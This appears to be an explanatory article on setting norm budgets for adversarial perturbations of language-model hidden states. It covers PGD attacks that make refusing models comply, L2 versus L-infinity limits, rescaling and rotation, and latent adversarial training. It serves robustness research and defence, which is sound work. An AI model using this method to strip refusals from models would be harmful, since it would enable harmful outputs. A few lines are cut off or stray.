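# Perturbation budgets for adversarial attacks on language model activations

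## What is a perturbation budget on a language model's activations?

A perturbation budget is a limit on how much an experimenter may change a language model's activations, the numbers it computes partway through, during a test. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. To test how firmly a model refuses, an experimenter can use an optimiser to search for a vector that makes the model comply, add that vector to the activations, and check whether the model still refuses. Without a limit on its size, the vector could overwrite the activations altogether, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the original refusal. The result therefore depends on the limit, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

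### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector learned in training, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and the smaller has 24. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

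Each of the two blocks computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so a token's vector after any layer is the sum of its starting vector and every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) likens it to a "working memory". A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, and is written h. It has d coordinates, and d is 2,880 in both gpt-oss models. The model converts the hidden state after the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

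All this adding tends to make the vectors longer. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that hidden states grew with depth, in some models far more than in others. To keep the blocks' inputs on a steady scale, models normalise. The gpt-oss and recent Llama models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g:

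RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The root mean square of h is its length (L2 norm) divided by √d, so before the gain is applied, the output always has length √d, about 54 in gpt-oss, regardless of the length of h. The block receives this rescaled copy, while h itself stays unscaled in the residual stream.

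Doubling the length of a hidden state h doesn't change what the next block receives, because only the direction of h matters there. The effect of a given budget therefore depends on the length of h. An added vector of length 10 can turn a hidden state of length 20 a long way, but it barely turns one of length 500. The added vector also stays in the running sum, so it reaches every later layer.

### Adding a vector under a limit

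The perturbed computation is simple to write down. The experimenter picks a layer, runs the model up to it, replaces h with

h + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The vector δ is the perturbation and ε is the budget. The bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size. The two common choices are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, and the same number ε allows very different vectors under each. The experimenter also has to say which tokens receive a perturbation. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, optimise a separate δ for every token of the prompt. The limit then applies to each token, and the total push grows with the length of the prompt.

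Random vectors take less compute than an optimiser, but they are unlikely to expose rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the standard reason for using an optimiser. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a search that aims for failure may find it quickly. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put forward as the strongest attack on image classifiers that relies on gradients alone. PGD is applied to hidden states as follows.

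1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point inside the budget.
2. Run the model with δ in place and compute a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. In a refusal test the loss is low when the model assigns high probability to a compliant answer.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each coordinate of δ the direction and rate at which the loss changes, and move δ a small step downhill.
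4. If δ now lies outside the budget, pull it back to the nearest allowed point, and return to step 2.

Under an L2 limit, if a step makes δ longer than ε, the optimiser shrinks δ to length ε and keeps its direction. For example, if ε is 6 and δ has length 8, it multiplies δ by 0.75. Under an L-infinity limit, it clips each coordinate to lie between −ε and ε, as *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had already done with image pixels. In one of their attacks, Jiang and colleagues take ten steps of ε/4, enough to reach the edge of the budget and then move along it in search of a better direction.

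A successful attack shows that a damaging vector exists within the budget, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none exists. PGD may have missed one, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing the true worst case is usually intractable. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tested small image classifiers, and the result may not carry over to language models. Researchers can always check the search by increasing ε. A larger budget contains every vector that a smaller one does, so the true success rate cannot fall as ε grows. If the measured rate does fall, either the search got stuck or it is lowering a loss that no longer tracks compliance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer,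 Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term "hardness inversion" for any case where a defence scores better against a strictly stronger attacker, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

### Scoring the answers

Such a test usually measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the perturbed model's answer as harmful compliance. The judge is normally another language model, since an experiment can produce many thousands of answers. Jiang and colleagues use the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, Zhang and Sun (2026) use Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety-screening model.

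Judging answers is harder here than with ordinary jailbreaks because a perturbed model can wander off topic or produce nonsense instead of refusing or complying. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the vectors that enter the first layer. They therefore sort answers into safe, unsafe and degenerate. Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting, and the researchers then read every answer it had marked unsafe. Automatic scorers can also disagree. When Jiang and colleagues perturbed the final layers, a reward model (a model that gives text a continuous score, here for harmlessness) detected no damage in places where the HarmBench classifier still found compliance.

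The rule for counting successes matters as much as the judge. Dubey and colleagues run each request 20 times and count it as broken if any run is unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B fails on 8% of requests by that rule with no noise, and Mistral-7B fails on 99%, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the undisturbed model. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacks one layer at a time. For one Qwen model, the success rate is 89% if success at any layer counts, and 45% at the most vulnerable layer. A careful study also reports a matched random control, a perturbation of the same size in a random direction, to separate the effect of choosing the direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

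### Where the limit came from

Norm limits came to this field from image classification, where a small budget stood for a change that people could not see. Such a change left the correct label the same, so if the classifier's answer changed, the new answer had to be a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to bright, so a classifier should not respond to a smaller change. In their best-known demonstration, ε is 0.007, the size of the smallest bit, and the altered photograph looks the same as the original, but the classifier's answer changes. A larger ε fools the classifier more often but is easier for a person to notice, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples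 Library* (2016) explains.

Even for images, a small perturbation budget only loosely matched what people notice or what real attackers need. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change under any of the usual norms. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues agree that the limit is unrealistic but defend it as precise enough to test. They also argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers.

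For activations the original reason disappears. Nobody looks at a hidden state. A user sees the prompt and the answer, and a change of any size in between is equally invisible. (The reason was already in trouble for prompts. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, observe that any change to a prompt is perceptible, which makes it hard to say what a bounded attacker on a language model would be.)

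Hidden states also lack the fixed scale that pixels have. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note that pixels have comparable ranges of values while individual neurons may not, so using a plain norm needs some justification. The scale can also change in response to the perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with perturbed hidden layers, networks whose activations had no upper bound ended up with activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size was negligible by comparison.

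The fallback defence is weaker for activations as well. Casper and colleagues point out that some hidden states correspond to no real input, so an attacker who can only type prompts cannot produce them. If a model stops refusing at h + δ, there may be no prompt that produces that state. Jiang and colleagues accept this and do not claim that prompting alone could exploit the weaknesses they find.

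### What the limit is for

Human perception can't serve as the standard for activ
perturbations, so researchers have to justify a budget by the purpose of the test. They have had three purposes in mind, which lead to budgets of different sizes.

One purpose of a perturbation budget is to model an attacker who can alter activations. Zhang and Sun assume an adversary who has a model's weights and can both record and steer its hidden states, which is realistic for any model that people can download. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that once such weights are public, determined attackers can fine-tune away the refusals and the company cannot revoke access. The only limit on how much such an attacker can perturb the activations is that the answer must stay coherent enough to be useful, which argues for a large budget or perhaps no limit.

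Another purpose is to make models more robust through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an optimiser perturbs its hidden states. Casper and colleagues say they want robustness to failures that developers have not foreseen, not to an attacker with access to those states. The budget is then a training setting, judged by how well the resulting model does on other tests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), attack success fell steadily as the L2 budget used in training grew to ε = 1, and larger budgets helped little.

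The remaining purpose is to measure how close a refusing model is to complying. Carlini and colleagues describe two ways to measure robustness. One fixes a budget and records the worst loss within it, and the other finds the smallest perturbation that succeeds and averages its size over many examples. For a refused prompt, the size of the smallest successful perturbation is the critical radius, at which the model switches from refusing to complying. A budget used for measurement has to be small enough to distinguish between models, because if ε is so large that every model complies, a fragile refusal and a sturdy one get the same score.

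Papers do not always say which purpose they have in mind, and they use the word "small" for all of them. Gu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both call their perturbations small, but the sizes are very different. Gu and colleagues, who describe their shifts as "minor", rescale δ before adding it so that its coordinates have the same mean and standard deviation as those of h. The squared length of any vector equals d × (mean² + standard deviation²), so their δ is exactly as long as the hidden state. In the main attack of their audit, Jiang and colleagues allow an L2 length of 6% of the average hidden state, about one seventeenth as much. The two perturbations also differ in how far they can turn the hidden state, which matters because the next block receives its direction. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to h, so one of equal length turns the hidden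 state by about 45 degrees. A vector 6% as long can turn it by three and a half degrees at most.

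## What do L2 and L-infinity limits each allow?

In another of their attacks, Jiang and colleagues limit each coordinate of δ to 0.5% of the largest coordinate anywhere in the prompt's hidden states. This limit and the 6% limit apply to different norms, so they can allow perturbations of nearly the same length even though 0.5% is a twelfth of 6%.

### Two norms and their shapes

For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, the two norms are

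‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) and ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δ_d|).

Mathematicians call the set of vectors within a limit ε a ball, whatever its shape. The L2 ball is a disc in two dimensions and an ordinary ball in three. The L-infinity ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. In d dimensions it is a hypercube with 2^d corners. The L2 distance from the hypercube's centre is ε to the centre of each face and ε√d to each corner.

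The shape also affects PGD's projection step. Shrinking δ to fit an L2 limit keeps its direction, but clipping it to fit an L-infinity limit can change it. With ε = 1, the L2 projection takes (3, 1) to about (0.95, 0.32), while clipping takes it to (1, 1), which is 27 degrees from the original direction.

One inequality converts between the norms:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 and L-infinity norms of δ are equal when δ has a single non-zero coordinate. The L2 norm reaches its maximum of √d times the L-infinity norm when all d coordinates have the same absolute value, as they do at the corners of the hypercube. With thousands of dimensions, this factor is more than 30.

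As an illustration, suppose that a typical hidden state with d = 3,072, the size of Llama 3.2 3B, has length 50 and a largest coordinate of 10. An L-infinity budget of 0.5% of that coordinate is 0.05. A perturbation of 0.05 in every coordinate has length 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, or 5.5% of the hidden state's length. The 6% L2 budget is 3.0, so the two limits allow almost the same maximum length. The L-infinity percentage is much smaller because it is measured against the largest coordinate, 10, while the root mean square of the coordinates is only 0.9, and 0.05 is 5.5% of that.

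The two budgets still allow different perturbations. An attacker with the L2 budget can change a single coordinate by 3.0, which is 60 times what the L-infinity limit permits. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker has to spread a large perturbation across many coordinates, because a perturbation confined to ten coordinates has an L2 length of at most 0.16.

How much this matters depends on the gradient. For small δ, adding δ to h changes the loss by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient at h. The best perturbation under an L2 limit points opposite to g and lowers the loss by ε‖g‖₂. The best perturbation under an L-infinity limit moves every coordinate by ε, with the sign opposite to that of g, and lowers the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). If the coordinates of g follow a bell curve, the L-infinity perturbation lowers the loss by about 80% as much as the best L2 perturbation of the same length.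 If g has only one non-zero coordinate, that fraction falls to 1/√d, which is under 2% in the example.

PGD finds a perturbation close to the L2 optimum in cases simple enough to check. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) derived the best L2 perturbation for small linear classifiers and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and random perturbations scored about zero. Language models are far from linear, so this result supports the method but doesn't show that PGD gets as close to the optimum on them.

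The choice of norm also affects the random control. Jiang and colleagues draw the control for their L-infinity attack uniformly from the same hypercube. In the example, this control has an L2 norm of about 0.05 × √(3,072/3) = 1.6, while an attack that pushes every coordinate to its limit has an L2 norm of 2.8. The control could therefore be over 40% shorter than the attack, and some of the difference in their effects might come from length alone. This problem hardly arises with an L2 limit, because a uniform draw from a high-dimensional L2 ball lands very close to the surface. For their 6% attack, Jiang and colleagues match the control's L2 norm to the attack's.

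### Rotating the residual stream

An L-infinity limit depends on the directions of the coordinate axes, which are largely arbitrary. Suppose an engineer multiplies every hidden state by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and adjusts the weights to match. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues prove in *SliceGPT* (2024) that a model with RMS normalisation still computes the same outputs. They used rotations to compress models, gathering the less important information into coordinates they could then delete. If h is written as a row vector, the rotation works as follows.

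1. Multiply the table of starting vectors by Q, so that every token starts at hQ instead of h.
2. RMS normalisation divides hQ by its root mean square. Rotation leaves this unchanged, so the result is the old normalised vector, rotated.
3. Multiply the block's input weights by Qᵀ, the inverse of Q. This undoes the rotation, and the block carries out its original computation.
4. Multiply the block's output weights by Q, so that its update is rotated too and adds correctly to the running sum.
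5. After the last layer, multiply the matrix that produces the next-token scores by Qᵀ.

The learned gains in RMS normalisation act on single coordinates, so they have to be folded into the weights that follow before rotating the activations. *ConQuR* (2026) points out that the whole residual stream also has to share one rotation, because all the blocks add to the same sum. Some models use LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which breaks the rotational symmetry. *SliceGPT* solves this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMS normalisation.

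The equivalence also holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs of the same model from different random starts.

If a perturbation δ breaks a refusal in the original model, δQ breaks it in the rotated one. Both have the same L2 norm, so the two models are equally vulnerable under an L2 limit. Their measured success rates could still differ a little if the optimiser treats coordinates separately, as sign-based steps do. This equivalence does not hold under an L-infinity limit. Some rotation turns the perturbation with 0.05 in every coordinate into one with 2.8 in a single coordinate, which is 55 times the limit. Two models that answer every prompt identically can therefore get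 different robustness scores.

Stating the L-infinity budget as a share of the largest coordinate does not help, because a rotation can change that coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotates Llama 2 models to remove unusually large coordinates, which makes the activations easier to store at low precision. In the example, such a rotation would reduce the largest coordinate from 10 to roughly 3.3. A budget of 0.5% of the largest coordinate would then allow a perturbation of 1.8% of the hidden state's length instead of 5.5%.

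An L-infinity limit can still be useful because it stops an attacker from pushing a coordinate that normally stays small to an extreme value. Coordinates in trained models do not all behave alike. In a typical layer of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took values far outside the usual range.

I don't think this argument goes very far, though

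The uneven coordinates seem to be a by-product of training. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream, and these performed as well as the ordinary model. They mainly suspect Adam, the usual training optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this by showing that a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients first almost eliminated the extreme values. *S2D* (2026) reviews this work and also attributes the extreme values mostly to the optimiser.

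L-infinity is easier to justify for rounding errors. A model stored at low precision rounds each coordinate to a grid, so the error in each coordinate is at most half a grid step, and the possible errors fill an L-infinity ball. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument about pixels. The rotation argument does not apply to rounding, since *SpinQuant* (2024) claims unchanged outputs only at full precision. L-infinity is therefore suitable for testing whether a model still refuses after rounding. L2 is easier to justify for deliberate attacks, and it is also the usual choice in latent adversarial training, according to *Same Question, Different Words* (2025).

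### Tokens, layers and shared vectors

A norm and a number still do not fix a budget, because a prompt has many tokens and a model has many layers.

The biggest difference is whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole sequence. If each of 100 tokens receives a perturbation of L2 norm ε, their combined L2 norm is √100 × ε, ten times the limit for one token. A formula alone may not show which limit is meant. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the limit in a training run as ‖δ‖₂ < 6.0, where δ perturbs the hidden states of a prompt. If this limit applies to each token, the combined norm can be up to 60 on a 100-token prompt. If it applies to the whole sequence, the attacker can use up to 0.6 per token by spreading the perturbation evenly, or up to 6.0 on a single token.

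Unlike a limit on each token, a limit on the whole sequence lets the attacker concentrate the perturbation on the tokens that matter most. *TAVAT* (2020), a method for training language models on perturbed token embeddings, combines the two. It scales each token's perturbation by the size of that token's gradient relative to the largest token gradient in the sequence, then normalises the perturbation of the whole sequence.

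Prompt length can also affect a score indirectly. Jiang and colleagues summarise their L-infinity attacks with a Latent Vulnerability Score, which divides the loss of harmlessness by log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) plus a tiny constant. The norm covers all the prompt's tokens. If each token's perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.8, the total norm is 14 for a 25-token prompt and 28 for a 100-token prompt, so the same loss of harmlessness gives the longer prompt a score about 20% lower. The logarithm keeps the effect modest, but scores are still harder to compare between sets of prompts with different lengths.

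The experimenter also chooses whether to perturb only the prompt or the generated answer as well. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb only the prompt because the attacker and the model train towards different answers. A perturbed prompt still influences the answer, since the attention blocks carry information from it to every later token. An attacker who also perturbs the answer adds a new perturbation at each token, so the total perturbation grows with the length of the answer.

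Perturbations at different layers add up in a similar way, because each one stays in the running sum. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers. If the perturbations did not change the outputs of the blocks in between, four perturbations of length ε would add up to 4ε when they point the same way and 2ε when they are at right angles. They do change those outputs, so these figures are only a guide, but ε at four layers is clearly a larger budget than ε at one layer.

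Finally, the attacker may optimise a separate vector for each token or add one shared vector to every token. Jiang and colleagues use separate vectors in their PGD attack, and add a single fixed direction at every position in a steering test. Even with identical L2 norms, separate vectors give the optimiser far more values to adjust. The table compares some of these choices for an illustrative 100-token prompt with d = 3,072.

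| Rule | Longest perturbation of one token at one layer | Largest total L2 norm | Coordinates the attacker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 limit of 3 on the whole prompt | 3 | 3 | 307,200 |
| L2 limit of 3 per token, separate vectors | 3 | 30 | 307,200 |
| L2 limit of 3 per token, one shared vector | 3 | 30 | 3,072 |
| L2 limit of 3 per token at each of four layers | 3 | 60 | 1,228,800 |
| L-infinity limit of 0.05, separate vectors | 2.8 | 28 | 307,200 |

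### The number of coordinates as a budget

The last column of the table can serve as a budget in its own right. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate by controlling a given number of coordinates. He took a context of random tokens and a target of random tokens, and perturbed the hidden states of the first few context tokens, just after the embedding layer, to make the model produce the target exactly. For each setting he increased the length of the target, from one token to about a thousand, and recorded the length t_max at which the success rate fell to 50%. The results fitted a simple law:

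t_max = κfa/n

Here a is the number of tokens whose hidden states the attacker controls, f is the fraction of coordinates the attacker may change in each, and n is the number of contexts on which one perturbation must work at once, each with its own target. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, differs between models. For Pythia-1.4B it is about 128, so an attacker who controls one token's hidden state can dictate about 128 tokens of output. Fort tested twelve combinations of a, f and n on this model, and all lay close to the same line. Requiring one perturbation to work on eight contexts cut t_max from 124 tokens to 17, nearly the eightfold drop that the law predicts.

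To compare models, Fort converts κ into an attack resistance χ, the number of bits the attacker must control in the input to fix one bit of the output:

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

The hidden state has d coordinates of p = 16 bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V ≈ 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. Because these two bit counts are nearly equal, χ is also roughly the number of coordinates needed per dictated token.

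| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
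| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort describes the resistance as remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25. This description fits the Pythia family fairly well, even though its models differ fortyfold in size, but it fits the other models less well. Phi-1 has the same d as Pythia-1.4B but three times the resistance. Resistance evidently depends heavily on the number of coordinates, but it also depends on training.

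The preprint *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) did not limit the norm of its perturbations, so they could grow large. Fort ran Adam for 300 steps with no projection and named size-limited perturbations as a direction for later work. In one demonstration, he forced a chosen next word by changing 25 of the 1,024 coordinates of a single token. The largest change was 8.2, and together the changes had an L2 norm of about 18.

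Fort's result suggests that a refusal test without a norm limit would be too easy to be informative. At 20 coordinates per dictated token, an attacker who controls one hidden state with 3,072 coordinates could dictate about 150 tokens exactly. A refusal test requires less, since any compliant answer counts. This estimate extrapolates from small models and random text, but the margin is large.

The effect of the number of coordinates on an attack depends on which norm is limited. Suppose the gradient is spread evenly across coordinates and the perturbation is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Under a single L2 limit on the whole perturbation, giving the attacker four times as many coordinates doubles the reduction in the loss. Under an L-infinity limit, it quadruples the reduction, because the attacker can change each new coordinate by the full limit without changing the others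 less.

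## How is a budget scaled to the size of the activations?

An L2 limit of 6.0, like the one in the training run above, is 30% of a hidden state with norm 20 and 1.2% of one with norm 500. Comparing such limits between models, or even between layers of one model, requires measuring the hidden states. Most researchers therefore scale the limit to the size of the activations, but their rules can give very different limits for the same prompt.

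### One model at two scales

An engineer can multiply every hidden state in a model by a constant c without changing the model's answers. With RMS normalisation this takes only a few edits.

1. Multiply the table of starting vectors by c. Every token now starts at ch instead of h.
2. RMS normalisation divides ch by its root mean square, which is also c times larger, so the next block receives the same input as before.
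3. The block carries out the same computation. Multiply its output weights by c, so that the update it adds to the running sum is c times longer too.
4. After the last layer, the final normalisation removes c, and the next-token scores stay the same.

Models that use one table for both the starting vectors and the next-token scores need a separate, unscaled copy for the scores. In Gemma 3, the blocks normalise their outputs before adding them to the sum, so the engineer scales the gain of that normalisation. The scaled model doesn't match the original exactly, because normalisation adds a small constant under the square root. If that constant is 0.00001 and a typical coordinate is 0.9, the constant changes the normalised vector by less than 0.001%.

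Rescaling a model can make its activations c times as large without changing its answers. If a perturbation δ breaks a refusal in the original model, cδ breaks it in the rescaled one. A limit of ε = 6 on the rescaled model is therefore equivalent to a limit of 0.6 on the original when c = 10, and to a limit of 60 when c = 0.1. As a result, a test with a fixed budget can make one model look robust and the other fragile. A developer could pass such a test just by scaling up the weights.

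A relative budget removes this problem by dividing ε by ρ, the typical L2 norm of the hidden states at the perturbed layer. Rescaling the model multiplies ε and ρ by the same constant, so the ratio r = ε/ρ stays the same. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change r either, because rotation preserves L2 norms.

The relative budget r also limits how far an attacker can turn a hidden state h of typical length. A push at right angles to h turns it by arctan r. The largest possible turn, arcsin r, requires a push aimed slightly backwards. At 6%, both angles are about 3.4 degrees. At 100%, the attacker can cancel h completely, and above 100% can point the hidden state in any direction. The angle is worth tracking because the next block receives only the direction of h. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites experiments in which turning hidden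 states harmed language modelling far more than changing their length by a matched amount.

### Growth from layer to layer

The size of the activations also changes within a single model. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the hidden states grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. A fixed budget equal to 6% of the hidden state's norm at layer 5 is therefore only 1.2% of the norm at layer 41.

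One explanation is that later blocks cannot easily erase what earlier blocks wrote. They receive only a normalised copy of the hidden state, so they do not have the true length of what they would need to subtract. It is easier for them to write longer updates that outweigh the old content.

Newer models differ considerably in how much their activation norm grows across layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it covers. A fixed budget that starts at 6% of the norm would end at 1.4% in the first model and 4% in the second. The paper also gives a growth factor of 1.326 per layer for Qwen3-8B-Base. At that rate the norm would grow 4.4-fold in just over five layers, so the factor can't describe a steady rise through all 36 layers, and the total growth figures are safer to use.

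Some recent designs deliberately limit how much the activation norm grows with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes several. One scales down the normalised input of each block, by more in deeper blocks. Another normalises each block's output before adding it, and a third replaces the plain running sum with a learned combination that stays bounded. A correction that works for GPT2-XL may therefore be wrong for another model, so it is safer to measure the norm at every layer.

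Measuring ρ at every layer still doesn't make layers fully comparable. A perturbation keeps its original length in the running sum while the hidden state grows, so an early perturbation makes up a shrinking share of the total. It also passes through more blocks than a later one, and those blocks can amplify or counteract it.

### The scaling rules in use

A budget can be set as a fraction of the mean activation norm. Jiang and colleagues limit their L2 attack to 6% of ρ, the mean L2 norm per token at the perturbed layer. For steering, they add a fixed direction with a length between 3% and 24% of ρ, which they measure separately at each layer. One value of ρ can represent most tokens because the lengths of hidden states fall within a narrow range, as Guda confirmed in eighteen models.

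The experimenter also has to decide which model to measure ρ on. Jiang and colleagues compare safety-trained models with fine-tuned copies, and they measure ρ only on the original, so the same absolute budget applies to both. If fine-tuning had doubled the copy's norms, its relative budget would have been only 3%. They did train the copy to keep its ordinary outputs close to the original's, but by the rescaling argument, two models can have matching outputs and different norms. Light fine-tuning probably changes the norms very little, and researchers can check this by reporting the norms of both models.

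**A fraction of the largest coordinate.** The L-infinity attacks by Jiang and colleagues allow a fraction p of M, the largest coordinate anywhere in the prompt. Besides 0.5%, they set p to 0.05% and 0.1%. The longest perturbation of one token is then pM√d, which corresponds to a relative L2 budget of

r = p√d × M/ρ.

In the previous section's illustrative model (d = 3,072, M = 10, ρ = 50), the 0.5% setting came to 5.5%, and the two smaller settings come to 0.55% and 1.1%. The ratio M/ρ has no standard value, so the same percentage can allow very different perturbations in two models, or in two layers of one model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their vulnerability scores depend on the activation scale, and compare scores only within an architecture.

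**The hidden state's own mean and standard deviation.** Gu and colleagues don't choose a fraction at all. They start from any vector δ and replace it with

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's coordinates. The fraction on the right has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest of the formula gives it the mean and standard deviation of h. As noted earlier, this makes δ′ exactly as long as h, so the relative budget is 100%.

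A random δ′ turns h by about 45 degrees only if the mean of the coordinates is close to zero. If the mean is far from zero, h and δ′ point partly in the same direction and the turn is smaller. The 45-degree push also lengthens the hidden state by about 41%, while a perpendicular push of 6% lengthens it by only 0.2%.

In the gradient version of the attack, Gu and colleagues replace each coordinate of the gradient with its sign and then apply the same formula, so every coordinate of δ′ is close to either μ + σ or μ − σ. In the illustrative model, this changes each coordinate by about 0.9, 18 times the limit under the 0.5% rule.

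Gu and colleagues see it as an advantage that their rule has no strength setting to tune. The rule also adapts to every layer and token without further work. But it tests only one, very large budget, so it can't show how small a perturbation would have been enough.

They introduced the formula to stop perturbed models from producing nonsense, and their test of it also illustrates why absolute sizes mislead. Their random attack starts from a standard normal draw, whose length is about √d, or roughly 60 in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they used. Without the formula, this length acts as a fixed budget. They measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 6.5 without the formula and 7.8 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was about 623,000 without and 702 with. The most likely explanation is that the Llama model's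 hidden states are much shorter, so a vector of length 60 changes them far more. Its perplexity was oddly high even with no perturbation, at 886, so only the contrast between the results with and without the formula is informative.

### Massive activations

A few extreme coordinates can distort the budgets set by the first two rules. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of values in a model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. The largest values they recorded were 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B (median 0.2) and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B (median 0.3). For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B produced at most four massive activations among some 40,000 values.

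Massive activations occur in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they occupy two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they also appear on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations differ from outlier features, which are coordinates that take fairly large values on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

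The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the model performed as well as before when they replaced the massive activations with their averages, but that its perplexity became infinite when they set them to zero. They conclude that the model uses these values as constants. Later tokens also direct much of their attention to the tokens that have massive activations.

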